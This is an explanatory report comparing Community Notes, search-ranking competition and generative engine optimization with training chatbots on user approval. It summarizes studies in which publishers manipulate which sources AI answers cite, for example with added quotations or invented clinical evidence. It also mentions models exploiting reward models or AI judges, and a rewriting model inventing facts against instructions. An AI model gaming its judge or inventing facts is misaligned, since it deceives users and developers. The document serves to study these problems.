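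Most false posts never get a public note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, studied false posts about the midterms on X. It found that X had left 93.1% of them without a note and corrected 13, which implies a sample of about 188. Mantzarlis's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

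The requirement for agreement explains some of these gaps. If one camp wants to believe a false claim, its members may reject an accurate correction, which then does as badly as note A. Coverage should therefore be worst for the most partisan falsehoods. Many other notes get too few ratings. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of notes rated helpful has been falling since May 2024, and warns that people may stop writing notes if nobody sees them.

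Eight AI bots now write half of the Community Notes on X, according to an Indicator report linked from its *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. People still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* that an AI writer has to earn admission, and that the number of notes it may submit depends on how often its earlier ones succeeded.

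This selects AI answers by approval, but approval from one camp isn't enough. It should reward notes with solid evidence and neutral wording. It also gives developers a reason to avoid disputed claims, since a note about a fake photo is more likely to succeed than one about voter fraud.

### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Feeds choose among existing posts, so they can spread a falsehood only if somebody has posted it. A chatbot writes its own answers, and training can make it better at writing whatever its users approve of. This could make falsehoods more common, though in El and Zou's simulated social media training, disinformation rose for one model and fell for the other. A chatbot can also explain a dull or unwelcome fact in an appealing way, whereas a feed can only show the fact as somebody posted it or leave it out.

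People also use social media feeds and chatbots for different purposes. About half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed came from entertainment accounts, and someone may enjoy an outrageous post without caring whether it is true. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine usually wants a correct answer, so their approval should depend more on accuracy. They are also more likely to act on the answer, so an unnoticed error does more harm.

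Thousands of people may see the same post, and any of them can object to it or write a note, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. Developers could borrow the method of Community Notes by showing sample answers to raters who tend to disagree with each other and rewarding the answers that both sides find helpful. That might work for political questions. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, though, the important division is between the two people involved, and the chatbot has heard from only one of them.

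## Evidence from search ranking

People use search engines much as they use chatbots, to get answers, and publishers earn money when their pages rank high. Search companies have therefore spent decades ranking pages from competing publishers who adapt to the results. They have also learned to judge pages by more than users' first impressions.

### Links, clicks and raters

Links are the oldest sign of approval in web search. Google's founders treated a link as a recommendation and gave it more weight if many other pages linked to the page it came from. People who add a link have usually read the page they link to, so they know more about it than someone scanning a list of results. But publishers soon learned to buy links and build networks of sites that link to each other.

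Clicks are far more plentiful, but users click more on whatever appears at the top. Search engines can correct for this with a simple model:

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at the result × the result's appeal

Suppose 90% of users look at the first result and 27% click on it, while 20% look at the fifth and 10% click on it. The first result's appeal is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3, and the fifth's is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the fifth is more attractive.

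Even a corrected click shows only that the title and preview looked promising, because the user hasn't read the page yet. The user's behavior after the click is more informative. Someone who returns to the results within seconds was probably disappointed, and someone who reads for five minutes and stops searching was probably satisfied. But a person who reads that antibiotics cure colds may also stop searching, so this measure misses the same errors as a thumbs-up.

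Google also pays thousands of trained raters to judge samples of results. Following its guidelines, they consider a page's purpose, its author's expertise and the site's reputation. Google uses the ratings mainly to decide whether a proposed change to its ranking is an improvement. The raters have no stake in the answer and are told to investigate the source, so they should catch more falsehoods than the person who typed the query.

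In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) point out that search researchers usually measure usefulness by clicks and outside annotators' judgments of relevance. A page can do well on both without being useful, and publishers who optimize for these measures can widen the gap between measured and actual usefulness.

### Ranking competitions

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied how authors adapt by having 52 students compete for extra exam credit.

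1. Five or six students received the same query, such as "cheap internet", and an example of a relevant text.
2. Each wrote a text of up to 150 words.
3. A program ranked the texts using features that the students didn't know, including how well the words matched the query and some signs of quality.
4. The students saw the ranking and each other's texts, revised their own and competed again, for eight rounds in all.

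Students who lost copied those who won. Texts that lost at least four times before winning had become more like the earlier winners on many features, whether they had started with higher or lower values. A program given only the changes in the texts, with no information about how the ranking worked, could tell the next winner from the losers with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for predicting that every text would lose.

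Raifer and colleagues prove that copying winners makes sense for authors who don't know the ranking criteria. Suppose each feature has one best value and a text ranks lower the further it is from that value. If a 60-word text loses to an otherwise identical 100-word one, the best length must be above 60 words, so the loser should write more. The winner has no reason to change. Keeping the criteria secret therefore doesn't stop competitors from adapting to them.

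As the competition went on, annotators judged fewer of the texts relevant, and the program became worse at putting relevant texts first. Keyword stuffing, or repeating the words of the query unnaturally often, became rarer until the fifth round and then more common again. The researchers had increased the reward for a high rank in that round, and they suspect this is why keyword stuffing returned.

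But from the second round on, the researchers also ranked texts higher if they differed from the example, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. Some of the decline therefore came from this change, which was meant to encourage variety. Nobody checked whether the texts were true.

*Competitive Retrieval* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) found that students who competed on several queries at once copied past winners too. Copying also happens outside the classroom. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2020) found that real web pages that rose to first place had become more similar to earlier top pages, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the pages' authors were aiming for those queries.

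Authors can climb in search rankings without making their texts much worse. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes a program that revised texts to raise their rank. Its edits lowered quality slightly, but the results were at least as good as the students' texts. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), one kind of AI writer produced better texts than the students on average. Another kind did worse than the students, though 82% of its texts met the quality standard. The researchers designed these programs to preserve quality, which a publisher may not do.

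A search engine also influences what people write. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) biased the ranking in student competitions, which changed the length of the texts and how many of the query's words they contained. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland prove that the field's standard principle, always putting the page most likely to be relevant first, can be a mistake when authors respond to rankings.

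An invented example shows how the ranking that looks best for today's pages can lead to a poorer choice of pages later. Of the people who search for "jaguar", 60% want the animal and 40% want the car, and they visit only the first result. If an animal page always comes first, three equally good publishers will all write about the animal and get a third of the visits each. If a car page came first 40% of the time, one publisher could raise its share to 40% by switching to cars, and people who wanted the car would sometimes find a page about it.

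### Product reviews on Google and Bing

Bevendorff and colleagues followed a real contest between publishers and search engines from August 2022 to September 2023. They searched for the best product in each of 7,392 categories and repeated the searches about every two weeks for most of that time. They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results.

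Many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks or buys. This gives the publisher a reason to recommend a product whether or not it is good. Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, but on only 18% of those from a simple research engine that mostly matches words. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording on average.

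These signs of commercial pressure don't show that the reviews were wrong. Some reputable publications that test products also use affiliate links. The commercial engines returned more affiliate links partly because they were better at finding reviews, which made up 54 to 59% of their results, compared with 39% of the research engine's. Google told Fast Company that the study looked "narrowly at product review content" and so revealed little about overall search quality.

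Google's ranking updates had a clear but mostly short-lived effect. Several spam sites vanished after updates in the late summer of 2022, and pages with many affiliate links lost ground after later updates but slowly recovered between them. Bing started out worse and made larger cuts. The most link-heavy pages in its results had almost 70% fewer affiliate links in August 2023 than in February.

Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start, but the wording of the pages had become more repetitive on all the engines. The updates may have reduced a visible form of spam without improving the reviews.

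AI answers have since changed what publishers compete for. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four AI search engines, estimates that AI wrote about 16% of the sources they cited on politics, health and the environment. AI-written text can be accurate, and detection programs make mistakes. Most of the government pages the audit flagged came from two sites, one of them an archive of biomedical research papers.

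### Which pages AI answers use

When an AI answers from web pages, a model selects and summarizes them before the user sees anything. Publishers therefore compete first to be selected by the model.

Aggarwal and colleagues named this competition generative engine optimization in *GEO* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a query, rewrote one of them and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to earlier passages. Martinez (2026) reports in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that adding quotations raised a page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

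These results are partly encouraging, because quotations and statistics can make a page more useful. But as Martinez notes, the researchers did not rigorously check whether the added material was true, so the experiment can't show that the model favored real evidence over invented evidence. The experiment also guaranteed that the model received the rewritten page, while a real page first has to be found.

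Later tests were less favorable to rewriting. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tried similar methods on product descriptions, news, debates and general web questions. Martinez reports that only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant improvement. Moving a page higher in the list given to the model helped much more. *E-GEO* (2025) tested 15 rewriting rules on shopping queries, and Martinez reports that 10 had no effect or did harm.

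The two sets of results differ partly because Aggarwal and colleagues measured a page's share of the answer, while Puerto and colleagues measured how early the answer cited it. Chance also matters. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found so much variation between runs of the same query that efforts to rank high in AI answers may not work reliably.

When sources conflict, relevance seems to affect language models' answers more than credibility does. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects and gave them web paragraphs supporting each answer. The models tended to give the answer supported by the paragraph that was more relevant to the question. Features that people consider important, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, had little effect on the models' answers.

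A page can be highly relevant but wrong. "Antibiotics cure colds within 48 hours" is a more direct answer to a question about antibiotics and colds than a careful page on how viruses work. The models in that study, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, are several generations old, and newer ones may weigh sources better.

### When rivals use the same tactics

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested whether a model would accept claims of evidence when nothing else distinguished the products. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and ingredients, the models chose the real brand every time.

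The researchers then added invented clinical evidence to the descriptions of some of the made-up brands.

| Made-up brands claiming evidence | Recommendations for the real brand | Average share for each brand claiming evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The first brand to make such a claim received most of the recommendations. Once all nine made similar claims, the models mostly went back to recommending the familiar brand. They never recommended made-up brands that made no claims.

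This only loosely fits Chu and Hou's comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone follows their own interest and ends up worse off. The made-up brands had no recommendations to begin with, so those that made no claims lost nothing. When nine brands all made claims, they ended up very slightly ahead unless the claims cost something to write. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) provides a closer match. In its tests, pages that nobody rewrote lost visibility as their rivals optimized. When 80% of rivals had optimized, pages rewritten with a single tactic did worse than an ordinary page had done before anyone optimized.

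Competition among the brands removed most of the reward for lying, but it didn't reveal which claims were false. The models chose a familiar brand, and they would have done the same even if one of the nine had been an honest newcomer with a real clinical trial.

This is compatible with Wan and colleagues' finding that scientific references had little effect on their models. Chu and Hou's products were identical in every other way, so even a weak signal could decide the outcome. The models also differed in how easily they were misled. In direct contests with the real brand, stronger claims helped the made-up brand more with GPT-4o mini, where it won 92.5% of the time. With Claude, it won 55% of the time with a moderate claim and only 8.8% with the strongest version.

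*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer competition. A Gemini model ranked pages on six kinds of subject, and in each round a GPT model rewrote some of the losing pages to resemble the winners, with instructions to keep the facts. Every five rounds, a Claude model judged the quality of the pages.

After 20 rounds, resembling the winners was a weaker sign of quality on all six subjects. For general web questions, the correlation between resemblance and quality fell from 0.20 to 0.10. When the researchers rewrote pages toward random targets, the correlation also fell on one of three subjects, but by much less than in the real competition.

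Average quality hardly changed on several subjects and rose for retail products. The pages had come to look more like highly ranked pages without becoming much better or worse to read. The correlation between ranking and quality was also low from the start. About 3% of the rewrites that the researchers checked contained invented material, despite instructions not to invent any.

### Citations that win votes

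Users judge the finished answer, and citations affect that judgment too. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from AIs that search the web. Longer answers tended to win, as on other chatbot leaderboards, and so did answers with more citations.

The researchers had a language model check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. One standard deviation more supporting citations raised the odds of winning by 34% (a coefficient of 0.29), and one standard deviation more irrelevant citations raised them by 31% (0.27). Either increase would raise an even chance of winning to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

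This is a correlation, and an answer with many citations may be better in other ways. Some of the citations counted as irrelevant were close to the subject, or supported a claim the AI had inferred from the page. Miroyan and colleagues also didn't record whether voters opened the links. But if voters had checked sources carefully, irrelevant citations should have done much worse than supporting ones.

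Citations should make false claims easier to catch, as in Milgrom and Roberts's market, where sources can't forge evidence, but only if someone checks them. To a voter who never opens the links, citations work more like a confident tone than like evidence. A developer who trained a model on these votes would reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a good one.

Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines in which the sources fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the claim they were attached to. Today's systems may do much better. Developers could also penalize bad citations without relying on voters to notice them, because a program can check whether a page supports a claim.

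### A judge that keeps changing

A search engine differs from most of the judges in training experiments because its operators keep revising the criteria. They stop rewarding tactics that no longer indicate quality, but competitors then start optimizing for the new criteria.

How well this works depends on how often the company updates its ranking compared with how fast publishers adapt. Suppose each update cuts spam to 5% of the top results, and spam then grows by one percentage point a week. Spam averages 11% if the company updates every 12 weeks and 7% if it updates every 4 weeks. If AI writing tools let publishers adapt twice as fast, the company has to update twice as often to keep the same average.

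Changing the ranking criteria often helps only if the company can tell whether the new criteria are better. In the student competition, a change meant to encourage variety brought in irrelevant text. Google can test a change with its raters before launching it, and their judgments don't depend on the clicks that publishers are trying to win. A company that tested every change by clicks alone could replace one exploited measure with another.

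AI developers face a similar problem when a model learns to exploit a reward model or an AI judge. They can collect new judgments of the model's latest answers and retrain the judge, much as a search company updates its ranking. Continued training also kept the critic effective in the *RLAC* experiment on code.

Developers also have an advantage over search companies, which can't make publishers stop optimizing. A developer controls both the model and the judge, and can limit how far training goes or stop it when independent checks show that accuracy is falling. But developers don't control the web pages the model reads, and publishers will keep adapting those pages to whatever the model cites.
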